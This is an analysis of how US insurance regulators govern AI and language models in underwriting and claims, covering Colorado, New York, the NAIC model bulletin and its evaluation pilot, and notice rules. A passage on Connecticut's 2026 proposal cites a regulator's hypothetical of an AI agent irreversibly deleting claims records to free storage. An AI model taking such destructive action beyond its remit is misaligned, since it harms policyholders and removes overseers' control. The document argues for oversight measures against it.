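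The framework addresses only race, although the statute lists many more traits. According to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand AI-Related Governance*, the Division's proposed amendment would have removed that limit, but the adopted text keeps it. An insurer can therefore meet every requirement of the framework without checking whether its model treats disabled applicants worse. This is a serious omission for a system that writes phrases such as "doubtful adherence to treatment", since some disabilities make it harder to attend appointments. The statute still forbids unfair discrimination based on disability, but the regulation includes no procedure for detecting it.

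### The numerical tests Colorado has not adopted

This supervision is supposed to support numerical tests, but Colorado has not adopted any. In 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance circulated its *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity and test approvals, premiums and individual variables. The testing would have been annual (Mayer Brown, 2023). For auto insurance, the Division was still deciding what data to collect in the spring of 2025, when the American Academy of Actuaries commented on its template (*Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call*, 2025). That September, Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) described the testing standards as still under consideration.

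This left insurers with a duty to describe tests that did not exist. The Division first issued Bulletin B-10.004 in October 2024 to address the problem. The October 2025 version, *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (Colorado Division of Insurance, 2025), excused life insurers from describing their tests in the 2024 and 2025 reports, but the Division still expected a description in later ones. On June 10, 2026, the Division reissued the bulletin, extending the waiver to auto and health insurers and removing the end date, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The waiver now lasts for each line of insurance until the Division adopts testing rules for that line. The rest of Regulation 10-1-1 still applies.

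The 2025 amendment to the regulation also weakened the duty to fix problems. The 2023 text required a framework designed to remediate unfair discrimination "if detected". The amended text requires the detection to come "through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". The Division has established none, so nothing can trigger that duty at present. If an insurer found a racial gap with its own test, the statute's ban would still apply, and the insurer's principles would still have to ensure that its systems are reasonably designed to prevent unfair discrimination. But the regulation's explicit instruction to remediate would not clearly apply to that gap.

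Nearly five years passed between the governor's signature and the open-ended waiver. The delay gives some support to the industry's complaint that a standard based on outcomes is hard to turn into a workable rule. It doesn't show that the tests would fail, because nobody has had to run them. For now, Colorado insurers must document how they would look for racial disparities, but the state has not told them how to measure those disparities.

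### Whether Colorado's rules cover a language model

Neither the statute nor Regulation 10-1-1 mentions language models, so this analysis is based on their wording. The statute defines an algorithm as a computational or machine learning process "that informs human decision making". A language model that recommends a refusal to an underwriter easily fits that definition. But the regulation applies only to algorithms that use external consumer data.

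The insurer in the invented case uses external consumer data, because the model's input includes the data company's report. Suppose the insurer stops buying the report and gives the model only the application and the physician's notes. The insurer could then argue that it uses no external consumer data. If that is true of the whole company, an officer can sign an attestation saying so, following the instructions in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001*. The company is then exempt from the framework, including the board oversight and the inventory. Yet the model still receives the applicant's name and current address, and either may affect its output.

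The regulation leaves some room for a different answer. Despite the word "external", its definition depends on how the insurer uses a source and does not expressly require the source to come from outside. For life insurance, the definition covers any source that the insurer uses to supplement or supplant traditional underwriting factors, or to establish "lifestyle indicators", and it lists locations among its examples. An address on an application form is ordinary contact information when the insurer uses it to send a letter, but it starts to look like a lifestyle indicator if a model treats it as a sign of an unstable life. A remark about divorce in the physician's notes raises the same problem. The insurer therefore needs to know whether its model used the address before it can say whether the regulation applies.

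Medical records are harder to classify for life insurance than for health insurance. The regulation excludes an individual's medical records from external consumer data for health benefit plans, but not for life insurance. A life applicant's records probably don't count as external consumer data either, though the missing exclusion could suggest that they do. Physicians' notes are among the most traditional sources in life underwriting, and the statute separately protects medical information that is directly related to mortality. That protection may not cover everything a physician writes. A single cancelled appointment is behavioral information, but an insurer without data linking it to deaths would struggle to argue that it is directly related to mortality.

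The gap is clearer for health plans. The regulation does not cover a language model that reads only medical records and sorts prior authorization requests, even if the model delays some racial groups' requests more than others'.

The model's training text might also count as external consumer data. That text may include news about particular neighborhoods, writing that associates names with ethnic groups, and old prejudices about both. If the model draws on these associations when it reads an application, the training text has supplemented the underwriting file. The statute gives this argument some support, because it requires insurers to tell the commissioner about external data they use in the "development and implementation" of algorithms, and training is part of development.

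The arguments against counting training text as external consumer data are stronger. Almost all the statute's examples, such as credit scores and civil judgments, are facts about an identifiable consumer, whereas most training text has nothing to do with the applicant. The vendor chose the text, and the insurer usually has no list of what it contains, so the insurer could not describe each source in an inventory or show that it was credible and relevant, as the regulation requires. If training text counted, every use of a language model would be covered, and excluding medical records for health plans would achieve very little. A regulator who wanted that result would need to write it into a rule, and the statute does let the commissioner define external consumer data further for particular lines of insurance.

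The statute may cover a model that the regulation does not. One clause forbids an insurer to discriminate unfairly based on a protected trait in any insurance practice and does not mention external data. However, the three-part definition of unfair discrimination, which makes intent irrelevant, covers only external data and models that use them. The definition begins with "include", so unfair discrimination could take other forms, but the statute doesn't describe them. A Black applicant refused by a model that used only medical notes could cite the general ban, but it is uncertain whether unequal outcomes alone would prove a violation.

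### New York's approach to proxies and testing

New York avoids much of this problem by regulating the AI system as well as the data. In July 2024, its Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which treats AI systems and external consumer data as separate categories in underwriting and pricing. The letter can therefore cover a language model that reads only an application and recommends a refusal as an AI system, whether or not its training text counts as external consumer data.

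Under the letter, an insurer should show that external data have a clear, statistically significant and rational relationship to the risk, and do not serve as a proxy for a protected trait in a way that leads to unlawful discrimination. The letter also sets out a three-step assessment. The insurer first checks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated people, and can stop if it finds no such effect. Otherwise, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and must change the system if it finds none. If it does find one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs.

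The last step, which Colorado's statute lacks, could change the result in the moving-house example. An auto insurer might explain its $250 surcharge by showing that people who have just moved have more claims. If records of sudden braking predicted claims as well and produced a smaller gap between the groups, the insurer would have reason under New York's letter to use the braking records instead. For the invented life applicant, the insurer could run the model on past files with and without the address history and judgment. If the model's recommendations matched later deaths equally well without them, the insurer would have little reason to keep them.

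New York also expects insurers to test a system before they start using it, regularly afterwards and when they make material changes. They cannot rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a model does not discriminate. The letter also has rules on the reasons an insurer must give to consumers. But unlike Colorado's statute, it doesn't cover claims handling. It is also guidance on how the department interprets existing insurance law, so it has less legal force than a statute or a regulation. Like Colorado, New York sets no numerical threshold at which a disparity becomes unlawful.

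Other states may add testing duties. In December 2026 Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of insurers' AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). A duty to test AI does not always require an insurer to compare outcomes by race, since it can also test a model for accuracy, security or consistency.

### How Colorado's general AI law treats insurers

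Colorado also has a general law on automated decisions, but it does little to close the gap for language models in insurance. The original version, passed in 2024, would have required companies in many industries to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. In May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced it with a version that applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) explains that the new version drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk management programs and the annual impact assessments. The remaining requirements mostly concern notices, records, correction of inaccurate data and human review.

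Insurers subject to section 10-3-1104.9 automatically comply with the new law in the practice of insurance. This exemption depends on whether the insurance statute applies to the company, not on whether Regulation 10-1-1 covers the particular model. On the plainest reading, a life insurer whose language model reads only medical notes is exempt from the new law even if the model falls outside the regulation. A homeowners insurer seems to be exempt too, although the Division has not extended the regulation to homeowners insurance. Health plans have a second exemption, from most of the new law, because they are covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute.

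An insurer outside section 10-3-1104.9, such as a title insurer, must notify a consumer within 30 days if an automated system materially influenced an adverse decision. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The hypothetical life insurance applicant would have no right to that notice under the general law. But since May 2026, the same act has let the insurance commissioner adopt rules on what insurers must tell consumers.

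The exemption covers only the practice of insurance, so an insurer that uses AI to choose between job applicants must follow the general law like any other employer. Complying with the general law is not a defense to a claim under another law, including Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes. The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The final rules are due by January 1, 2027, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on that date.

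## The view that insurers should document and control their AI systems

Supporters of this view think an insurer should be able to show, in writing, that it controls its AI systems well enough to keep their decisions within the law. The NAIC's model bulletin takes this approach. A regulator may have no mortality data for "unstable circumstances" and no agreed test of outcomes by race, but can still find out who approved the model, how the insurer tested it and what the insurer did when the model made mistakes.

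They do not think this requires new legislation. The NAIC (2023) told insurers in its bulletin to comply with existing standards "regardless of the tools and methods" they use. The trade associations argued much the same two years later when they opposed a model law on AI. But uncontrolled AI can make inaccurate or unfair decisions more likely, so the NAIC also called for controls designed for AI. An examiner can inspect these controls before the insurer has refused anyone, whereas comparing outcomes requires many decisions and comparing decisions with deaths takes years.

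The approach also suits states that disagree about disparate impact. The bulletin has blanks for each state's statutes, so a state that forbids only deliberate discrimination can issue the same text as one that also forbids unequal effects.

### The legal basis and the written program

The bulletin relies on five model laws. Model law #880 bans unfair discrimination in trade practices, and #1780 bans it in property and casualty rates. The Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act (#900) sets standards for investigating and deciding claims, so the bulletin covers claims handling, which New York's circular letter does not. The Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Model Act (#305) requires insurers to report how they govern themselves, including how they oversee AI that affects consumers. The Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law (#693) sets out how regulators investigate insurers' treatment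 of consumers.

According to the bulletin, existing standards require at a minimum that decisions are not "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". The word "arbitrary" could matter a great deal for a language model. If the insurer in the invented case submitted the same application ten times and the model recommended refusal six times, the inconsistency would be enough to show that something is wrong, without mortality data or a racial comparison. But a bulletin cannot extend a statute, and the life clause of #880 does not mention refusals, so the applicant would still need a state law that forbids arbitrary refusals.

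Under the bulletin, every licensed insurer should have a written program for the AI systems that make or support its regulated decisions. The program should cover all the insurer's work, from product design to fraud detection, and each system from design to retirement. Senior managers who answer to the board should be responsible for it. An insurer can make the program part of its existing risk management or borrow a framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

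Much of the program is ordinary management and should settle who can approve a new system, what limits apply to automation, where the data come from and how the insurer checks the system's output. One suggested check is to compare a model's performance with expert review. In the invented case, experienced underwriters could assess 200 old applications without seeing the model's recommendations, and the insurer could count how often the two disagree. This would show whether the model agrees with underwriters, though both could be wrong about who dies early.

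Under the bulletin, examiners may request the program itself, the policies and training materials behind it, a list of models, the sources of each model's data, test results, vendor contracts and audits. They may also ask which AI systems the insurer left out of the program. But having no program does not automatically break the law, because the bulletin lets insurers show compliance in other ways.

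### Proportionality, notice and vendor contracts

An insurer should match its controls to the risk each system poses to consumers. It assesses that risk by considering the kind of decision, the possible harm, how much humans are involved in the final decision, how well it can explain the outcome to the consumer, and how much it relies on outside vendors. A chatbot that gives office opening hours therefore needs less supervision than a model that recommends refusing life insurance.

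The insurer makes this assessment itself, and the bulletin defines the "degree of potential harm" narrowly, as the severity of the adverse economic impact on a consumer. If a health insurer's model delays a scan by six weeks, the patient may lose no money but become much sicker. An insurer should also consider the type of harm, so it could count the illness, but the definition does not require this.

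Human involvement can also make a system look safer than it is. The underwriter in the invented case makes the final decision, so the insurer could justify lighter controls even if the underwriter accepts nearly every recommendation. According to NAIC minutes, Imsirovic suggested in August 2026 that a company should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. In Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), a company that sells software for claims letters warned that if every review ends in approval, the review may be a formality. Reviewers could also rarely disagree because the model is good. To tell the difference, an insurer could add deliberately wrong recommendations to a practice set and see whether reviewers catch them.

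The program should include a way to tell affected consumers that AI systems are in use and give them "appropriate levels of information" for the stage at which the systems are used. The bulletin sets no wording or deadline for this notice. A line on the application form might be enough, but it would not tell the refused applicant what "unstable circumstances" meant.

Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. They should investigate a vendor before relying on its product and, "where appropriate and available", obtain contract terms that let them audit the vendor and require it to cooperate with regulators. The word "available" matters because a small life insurer probably cannot renegotiate a large AI company's terms for access to its models. Imsirovic told the regulators that the right to test a system and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls.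 An insurer that has neither may not learn that its model has changed until the model's recommendations change.

### What the bulletin's wording leaves open

The bulletin clearly covers language models. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or text, influence decisions, and a model that recommends refusing an applicant fits that definition. It is less clear how much the insurer then has to do.

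The bulletin's wording on testing for discrimination is weak. Insurers "are expected to" have a written program, but the department only "encourages" them to develop and use tests for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination. (Klarkowski had objected to the word "bias", but it stayed in the final text.) The bulletin also includes validation and retesting among the matters that an insurer's controls should address, but these concern whether a system's output remains reliable in use. A model could be reliable in that sense and still treat racial groups differently.

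The bulletin's central term, "adverse consumer outcome", adds little protection of its own. The program is meant to reduce the risk of such outcomes, but the definition covers only decisions that harm a consumer "in a manner that violates" insurance standards. If a model refuses Black applicants more often and state law permits that disparity, the refusals are not adverse consumer outcomes, and the bulletin does not require the program to reduce them. The definition avoids creating new law through a bulletin, but it does not resolve the dispute between risk and outcomes.

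A further difficulty is that the bulletin defines both predictive models and generative AI, but many of its detailed controls apply specifically to predictive models. These controls include an inventory, detailed documentation, assessments of whether results are interpretable and repeatable, and a description of the methods for detecting unfair discrimination. Apart from its definition, generative AI appears once, in a note that testing should suit the type of system.

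The bulletin defines a predictive model as one that mines historic data to find patterns and predict outcomes that can support decisions. A language model learns patterns from old text, but it predicts more text. An insurer could argue that this makes it generative AI and not a predictive model, so the detailed controls do not apply. A regulator could answer that a model that outputs "refuse" is in effect predicting early death. The regulator has the better argument when the model recommends a decision, but a model that only summarizes medical notes is harder to fit into the definition.

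The part of the bulletin on examinations is broader than the earlier controls, since an examiner may ask for an inventory of both predictive models and AI systems. An insurer that reads those controls narrowly could therefore have to produce a record it did not think it had to keep.

The bulletin also does not mention prompts, the written instructions that can determine whether a language model summarizes a file or recommends a decision. Imsirovic told regulators that a company should know which prompts it uses, and that the system it needs to control includes the information the model retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. He gave the example of a cybersecurity test in which the UK's AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million, and their performance on simulated attacks improved by 59 percent with no retraining. An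 insurer that approves a model once and then changes its setup could be running an untested system.

### Adoption by the states

By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). Twenty-one did so in 2024 and four in 2025, most recently Hawaii in December. The NAIC's map does not show whether each kept the full text.

The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own rules or guidance. The Texas bulletin dates from 2020 and California's from June 2022, both before ChatGPT's release. The other 22 states, including Florida and Ohio, had neither, although their existing insurance laws still apply to AI.

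Connecticut issued its version, Bulletin MC-25, in February 2024. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) points out that MC-25 adds an annual certification requirement to the NAIC's text. The certification gives insurers a reason to review their programs every year, and it gives the department a statement to compare with what an examiner later finds. But the bulletin also replaced an earlier Connecticut notice on big data, which had its own certification, so Day Pitney thought the new text might reflect a softer approach to data.

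### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

The bulletin describes the records an examiner may want. An NAIC working group has been developing a separate questionnaire, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and, by August 2026, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). It adds to the handbooks that examiners already use to check insurers' finances and treatment of consumers. The August draft, version 5.0, has four exhibits and states that its questions create no new requirements for an insurer's AI program.

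| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What an examiner might learn in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each area of its business, with separate counts by model type for those that directly affect consumers or finances, and a list of models | Underwriting uses one generative model that directly affects consumers |
| B | Its written AI program, through a narrative or a checklist | Who oversees the model, and how the insurer reviews it |
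| C | Details of each high-risk model, including version, vendor, limitations and tests | The model advises a human, and when the insurer last tested it |
| D | The types of data each model uses, and their sources | The model uses medical data and addresses, and a named company sold the report |

Examiners can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the answers show little risk. The exhibit improves oversight of language models because it separates generative and agentic models from conventional formulas. An agentic system takes several steps towards a goal without human input at each one. An examiner could see, for example, that an insurer uses three generative models in claims and none in pricing. The counts by type leave out models that only provide information, such as one that summarizes medical records, though these should appear in the total number of systems.

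Exhibits C and D fit language models less well. An insurer must give a model's name and version but not its prompt. Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, such as driving behavior, crime statistics and income, but has no row for free text written by a physician or adjuster. It has a row for age, gender and race, but an insurer that never collects race might not report it there, even if its model can infer race from names and addresses. The model's training data would be even harder to describe. Regulators can add questions to fill these gaps if they know about them.

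The insurer also decides which models count as high-risk, and should consider materiality when it does. The draft defines materiality as the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. A model that wrongly refused 300 applicants a year would barely affect a large insurer's accounts. Exhibit A includes separate counts of effects on consumers, but the instructions are unclear about whether the financial threshold also limits those counts.

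### The pilot and the September revision

Twelve states began testing the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Florida and Louisiana are on neither of the NAIC's May lists, so states evidently did not need their own AI guidance to take part.

In August, Wisconsin's commissioner, Nathan Houdek, told the working group that the states had met almost weekly. Some had used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others had sent it separately. Each state could change the questions. Nicole Crockett of Florida called the process effective because the states had collaborated closely. Both officials described how the pilot ran, but neither reported results on how insurers' systems treated consumers. Because states used different questions in different settings,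 the answers will be hard to combine.

Feedback from the pilot led to version 5.0, which the working group planned to release in September for 30 days of public comment. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary of changes lists an explicit request for a model inventory, new questions about explainability and vendor oversight, and a definition of agentic AI. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the pilot's scope as broader. The new machine learning guidance also lets a regulator narrow the inquiry after seeing an insurer's answers to Exhibit A, for instance if the insurer uses only generalized linear models.

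Two more versions were due after version 5.0. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, version 6.0 would have 14 days of public comment, and regulators would then consider adopting version 7.0 at the NAIC's fall meeting, scheduled for November 14 to 17 (NAIC, *2026 Fall National Meeting*, 2026). Any final text could differ from version 5.0, and a state would still have to decide whether to use it.

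### Connecticut's 2026 proposal

Connecticut has since proposed going further than its 2024 bulletin. Insurers would need to test AI in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions, Rodriguez reported on December 4, 2026. If Connecticut adopts the proposal as a binding rule, the testing that the department now encourages would become mandatory.

The power to halt a system matters most for agentic AI. If a model only recommends refusals, an underwriter must agree before anyone is refused, but an agent with access to the claims system could pay or close hundreds of claims before anyone noticed a mistake. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada imagined an agent that irreversibly deletes an insurer's claims records to free storage space. Halting the agent afterwards would not restore the records. Imsirovic said insurers should also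 limit what an agent can do, log its actions and be able to return the system to a safe state.

Imsirovic also described how quickly tools for AI agents were spreading outside insurance. The UK institute, working with the Bank of England, reviewed more than 177,000 of them over 16 months. During that time, tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65 percent. The number of servers that could make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures do not measure insurers' use, but they suggest that a rule on halting agents would soon apply in practice.

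### Vendors and third-party models

An insurer can document only what its vendor tells it, and state insurance departments mainly regulate insurers. A separate NAIC working group is trying to address this problem. Its main goal in October 2025 was to give regulators access to third-party data and models, according to NOLHGA (2025), the national organization of the associations that protect life and health policyholders when an insurer fails. The group's chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, was drafting a framework with three other states.

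Silverstein (2026) reported in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* that in March 2026 the group discussed revising its proposed framework. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the proposal includes a registry of vendors that supply AI models and datasets to insurers.

A registry could save each state from identifying the same vendors separately. It could also show when many insurers depend on one supplier, which Imsirovic considered a risk to the whole market because a single weakness could affect them all. The registry's usefulness would depend largely on who has to register. Suppose a small software company sells an underwriting assistant that runs on a large AI developer's model. If only the software company registers, regulators will know who sold the assistant but may learn little about the model that wrote "unstable circumstances". Even the developer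 may be unable to explain the phrase, though it could say when the model changed and perhaps let the regulator test the old version.

### Objections from insurers and consumer advocates

Trade groups representing most of the industry objected to the evaluation pilot in a joint letter of December 5, 2025. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, they complained that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no set duration and might begin before the public could comment on the final questionnaire. They also feared that states would penalize companies for negative findings in what was supposed to be a trial.

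That fear was reasonable. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers to treat a request as an early "exam-style inquiry" that could influence what regulators examined later. A promise not to judge compliance by the answers, like the one in the NAIC's health survey, might have eased it, but some states were using the questionnaire in examinations, which are meant to judge compliance.

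Confidentiality is a related problem because a model inventory and vendor contracts can contain trade secrets. Under version 5.0, each state keeps an insurer's answers confidential as far as its own law provides, and regulators should cite the laws that protect the answers. An insurer that answers several states may therefore get different protection in each.

A company may also have to answer the same questions several times. The draft lets it point to an earlier submission in any state, and regulators may accept that submission if it is still current, but they do not have to. A company can also suggest using its existing inventory in place of Exhibit A, and regulators should limit their questions to the subject of the examination. These are sensible answers to the complaint about burden, but most depend on individual regulators showing restraint.

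Consumer advocates who want outcome tests have a different objection, that an insurer can produce all this paperwork without learning whether its model discriminates. It could have a board committee, a full inventory and well-drafted vendor contracts while its model refuses Black applicants twice as often as white applicants with the same expected mortality. The bulletin encourages insurers to check for this but does not clearly require it.

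Supporters of documentation can answer that examiners are free to ask about unfair discrimination. Exhibit C includes a question about testing for it, and an insurer that has done no testing would have to say so. The bulletin also warns insurers to expect questions about outcomes, whether or not they have a written program. A state with enough staff and a way to estimate race could request the decisions and compare them by race itself.

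Records also make later tests possible. To rerun the invented application, an examiner would need the same version of the model, its prompt and settings, and the file exactly as the model received it. If the insurer kept only the recommendation, nobody could check whether removing the address would have changed it. The bulletin includes record retention among the controls an insurer should have but does not specify these items. Good records also achieve little without tests that use them, and Colorado still lacks such tests.

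## What reasons an insurer must give

A refused applicant sees only a notice, not the insurer's model inventory or test results. No single law sets out what an American insurer must write in that notice. The requirements depend on the state, the type of insurance, the source of the insurer's information, and whether the insurer turned down an application or a claim.

### The federal notice and *Safeco v. Burr*

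The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies in every state. It requires anyone who takes an adverse action based "in whole or in part" on a consumer report to notify the consumer (15 U.S.C. § 1681m(a)). A consumer report comes from a consumer reporting agency, a company that collects information about people and supplies it to lenders, insurers and others. It can cover a person's reputation or way of life as well as their debts. In the invented case, the data company's report on the applicant's addresses and civil judgment is probably a consumer report, but the physician's notes probably are not, because a treating physician is not a reporting agency.

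The notice must give the agency's name, address and telephone number. It must describe the consumer's rights to get a free copy of the report within 60 days and to dispute errors in it. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The section does not require the insurer to explain the decision either.

An insurer that used a credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. This requirement may not cover many insurance scores, because the Act defines a credit score as one that lenders use to predict credit behavior, such as default. A score designed to predict insurance claims arguably falls outside that definition. Another part of section 1681m lets consumers ask about information that came from someone other than a reporting agency, but it applies only to credit. For insurance, consumers have a similar right only when the information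 came from the insurer's corporate affiliate.

In 2007 the Supreme Court decided when an insurer must send the notice. GEICO used credit scores to place auto customers with one of four subsidiaries that charged different prices. It offered Ajene Edo a standard policy, at more than its best price, and sent him no notice. GEICO had also calculated a "neutral" score that left out his credit history, and it would have made him the same offer with that score.

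In *Safeco v. Burr* (reproduced by FindLaw), the Court held that the first price an insurer offers a new customer can be an adverse action. It also held that a price is "based on" a credit report only if the report was a necessary condition of the increase. GEICO would have charged Edo, one of the applicants, the same price without his credit report, so it owed him no notice. The Court feared that if everyone without excellent credit received a notice, people would ignore them.

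Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, rejected this reading. He thought an insurer that reviewed a report before acting should have to send the notice, because what a company did matters more than what it might have done. He also pointed out that insurers choose their own neutral score. If they set it low, most people whose credit reports cost them money will never be told.

GEICO could apply the test by putting the neutral score into its formula and recomputing the price. An insurer that uses a language model would have to run the file again without the report, and the answers may vary between runs. Suppose the model recommends refusal in nine runs out of ten with the report and in five out of ten without it. The report made refusal more likely, but nobody can say whether it was necessary for this applicant's refusal, and *Safeco* does not cover that situation. Leaving out the report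 might also make the model more likely to recommend refusal. If a human underwriter made the final decision, the insurer has to work out what that person would have done without the report.

The safest course is to send the notice whenever the model received a consumer report. The Act does not forbid unnecessary notices, although they would bring back the junk mail problem that worried the Court.

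### State laws based on the NAIC's privacy model

The duty to state actual reasons comes mainly from state law. Several states based their laws on the NAIC's model law #670. The NAIC's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act* (2020) is a working draft that prints the model law's text with proposed changes and comments. The duty applies when an insurer makes an "adverse underwriting decision" on individually underwritten cover. Such decisions include refusing cover, terminating it and, in life and health insurance, offering it at a higher than standard rate.

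Under #670, a property and casualty insurer must explain a higher price only if it based the price on information that differs from what the customer supplied. An auto insurer that charges more after finding a speeding ticket the customer left out must give its reasons. It does not have to give them if its language model raises the price because of the customer's own account of her commute.

The Illinois statute, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions*, follows #670 closely. The insurer or agent responsible for the decision must either give the specific reasons in writing or tell the person that they can ask for them. The person has 90 business days to ask, and the insurer then has 21 business days to provide:

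- the specific reasons, if it has not already given them in writing;
- the specific items of information that support those reasons;
- the names and addresses of the institutions that supplied those items.

The insurer may send medical information to a doctor the applicant chooses, rather than directly to the applicant. It may also withhold some claim-related information if it reasonably suspects fraud or another listed kind of misconduct.

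The Arizona Legislature's *Reasons for adverse underwriting decisions* allows insurers the same choice between giving reasons and offering to provide them on request. So do California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the Massachusetts Legislature's *Adverse underwriting decision*. Minnesota is stricter. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Reasons for Adverse Underwriting Decisions* requires the insurer to give the specific reasons in writing whether or not the applicant asks. In the other four states, an applicant who doesn't write back to ask for the reasons may never learn them.

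#670 also lets people see and copy the information an insurer has recorded about them and ask for corrections. The insurer has 30 business days to make the correction or explain why it will not. A person who still disagrees can add a statement to the file, and the insurer must include it whenever it passes on the disputed information.

These rights work better for facts than for a language model's opinions. The hypothetical applicant could prove that the civil judgment belongs to someone else with the same name, but no document could disprove "unstable circumstances". #670 defines personal information as information gathered in connection with an insurance transaction, and a phrase written by the insurer's own software was arguably not gathered. One comment in the 2020 draft raised a similar doubt about consumer profiles that companies compile themselves.

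If the recorded information is in code, the insurer must supply an accurate translation in plain language. The drafters were presumably thinking of abbreviations and code numbers. An insurer that stores an applicant's file as an embedding could not easily translate the embedding's numbers. It could supply the original text, but that would not show what information the embedding had kept or lost.

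Another comment proposed clarifying that an insurer does not meet its duty by "simply referencing a report or risk scoring model". This was only a proposal, so an insurer in a #670 state could still argue that "our model's recommendation" is a specific reason. That argument would be weak because the applicant can also demand the items of information behind the reason, and a bare reference to a model supplies none.

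### Credit information and denied claims

Many states have a further rule, based on a model law NCOIL adopted in 2002, for auto and homeowners insurers that use credit information. The insurer must describe up to four factors that most influenced the adverse action, clearly enough for the consumer to identify the basis for the decision. General terms such as "poor credit history" or "poor credit score" are not enough. However, the model law accepts the standard explanations that credit agencies and other vendors supply. These explanations, called reason codes, are short reasons chosen from a fixed list, such as too many recent credit applications.

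NCOIL (2022) later drafted a similar rule for adverse actions based on external consumer data, which would have required the insurer to name up to ten primary influences. The adopted version, the *Insurance Underwriting Transparency Model Act* (NCOIL, 2023), applies to personal auto and homeowners insurance and calls for clear, specific notice of the principal factors. It has no force until a state enacts it. Neither the act nor the credit rule would help the invented life insurance applicant, but the ban on phrases like "poor credit history" is a useful comparison, since "unstable circumstances" is at least as vague.

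The NAIC's Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act (#900) requires an insurer that denies a claim or offers a compromise settlement to promptly give a reasonable and accurate explanation of the basis for doing so. As under #880, one poor explanation does not usually violate the act. Under the NAIC's companion regulation for property and casualty claims, an insurer that denies a claim because of a specific policy provision must also refer to that provision in the denial.

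Suppose a homeowners insurer's language model reviews a burst-pipe claim and writes that the damage is "consistent with long-term neglect". The homeowner can't tell from this which part of the policy excludes the damage. A better explanation would cite the exclusion for gradual leaks and the adjuster's photographs of old mold behind the sink. The homeowner could then respond that the mold came from an earlier leak the insurer had already paid for.

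Explanations of claim denials are easier to check than explanations of underwriting decisions. If an insurer denies a claim because the policy excludes mold damage, a court can check whether the policy contains that exclusion, which the model may have invented, and whether the photographs show mold. It can then decide whether the insurer owes the money without knowing why the model recommended denial. An applicant for life insurance usually has no contract to enforce, so the insurer's actual reason matters much more.

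### New York's circular letters

New York has the most detailed rules on the reasons insurers must give. The state's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter on life underwriting in January 2019, after investigating how insurers used external data. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Department of Financial Services Addresses Use of External Consumer Data* (2019), an insurer using such data must give the reasons for any adverse underwriting decision, details of all the information it relied on, and the specific source of that information. The insurer cannot justify a vague answer by saying that a vendor's algorithm is proprietary. Failing to disclose the important parts of an algorithmic underwriting process may itself be an unfair trade practice.

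The rule on vendors is important for language models because few insurers build their own. An insurer still owes the applicant specific reasons even if the vendor won't reveal how its model works. To give those reasons, the insurer needs to know which facts in the file led to the refusal. It may not need the model's parameters for this, and could investigate by testing the model if its contract allows.

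The 2024 letter, which also governs how insurers test for discrimination, extended the disclosure rules beyond life insurance. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains that the letter incorporates the general obligations of the 2019 letter. An insurer must tell people whether it uses AI systems in underwriting or pricing, whether it uses data about them from outside vendors, and that they can request the specific data behind the decision. If external data disqualify an applicant from AI underwriting, the insurer must offer a way to review those data for accuracy.

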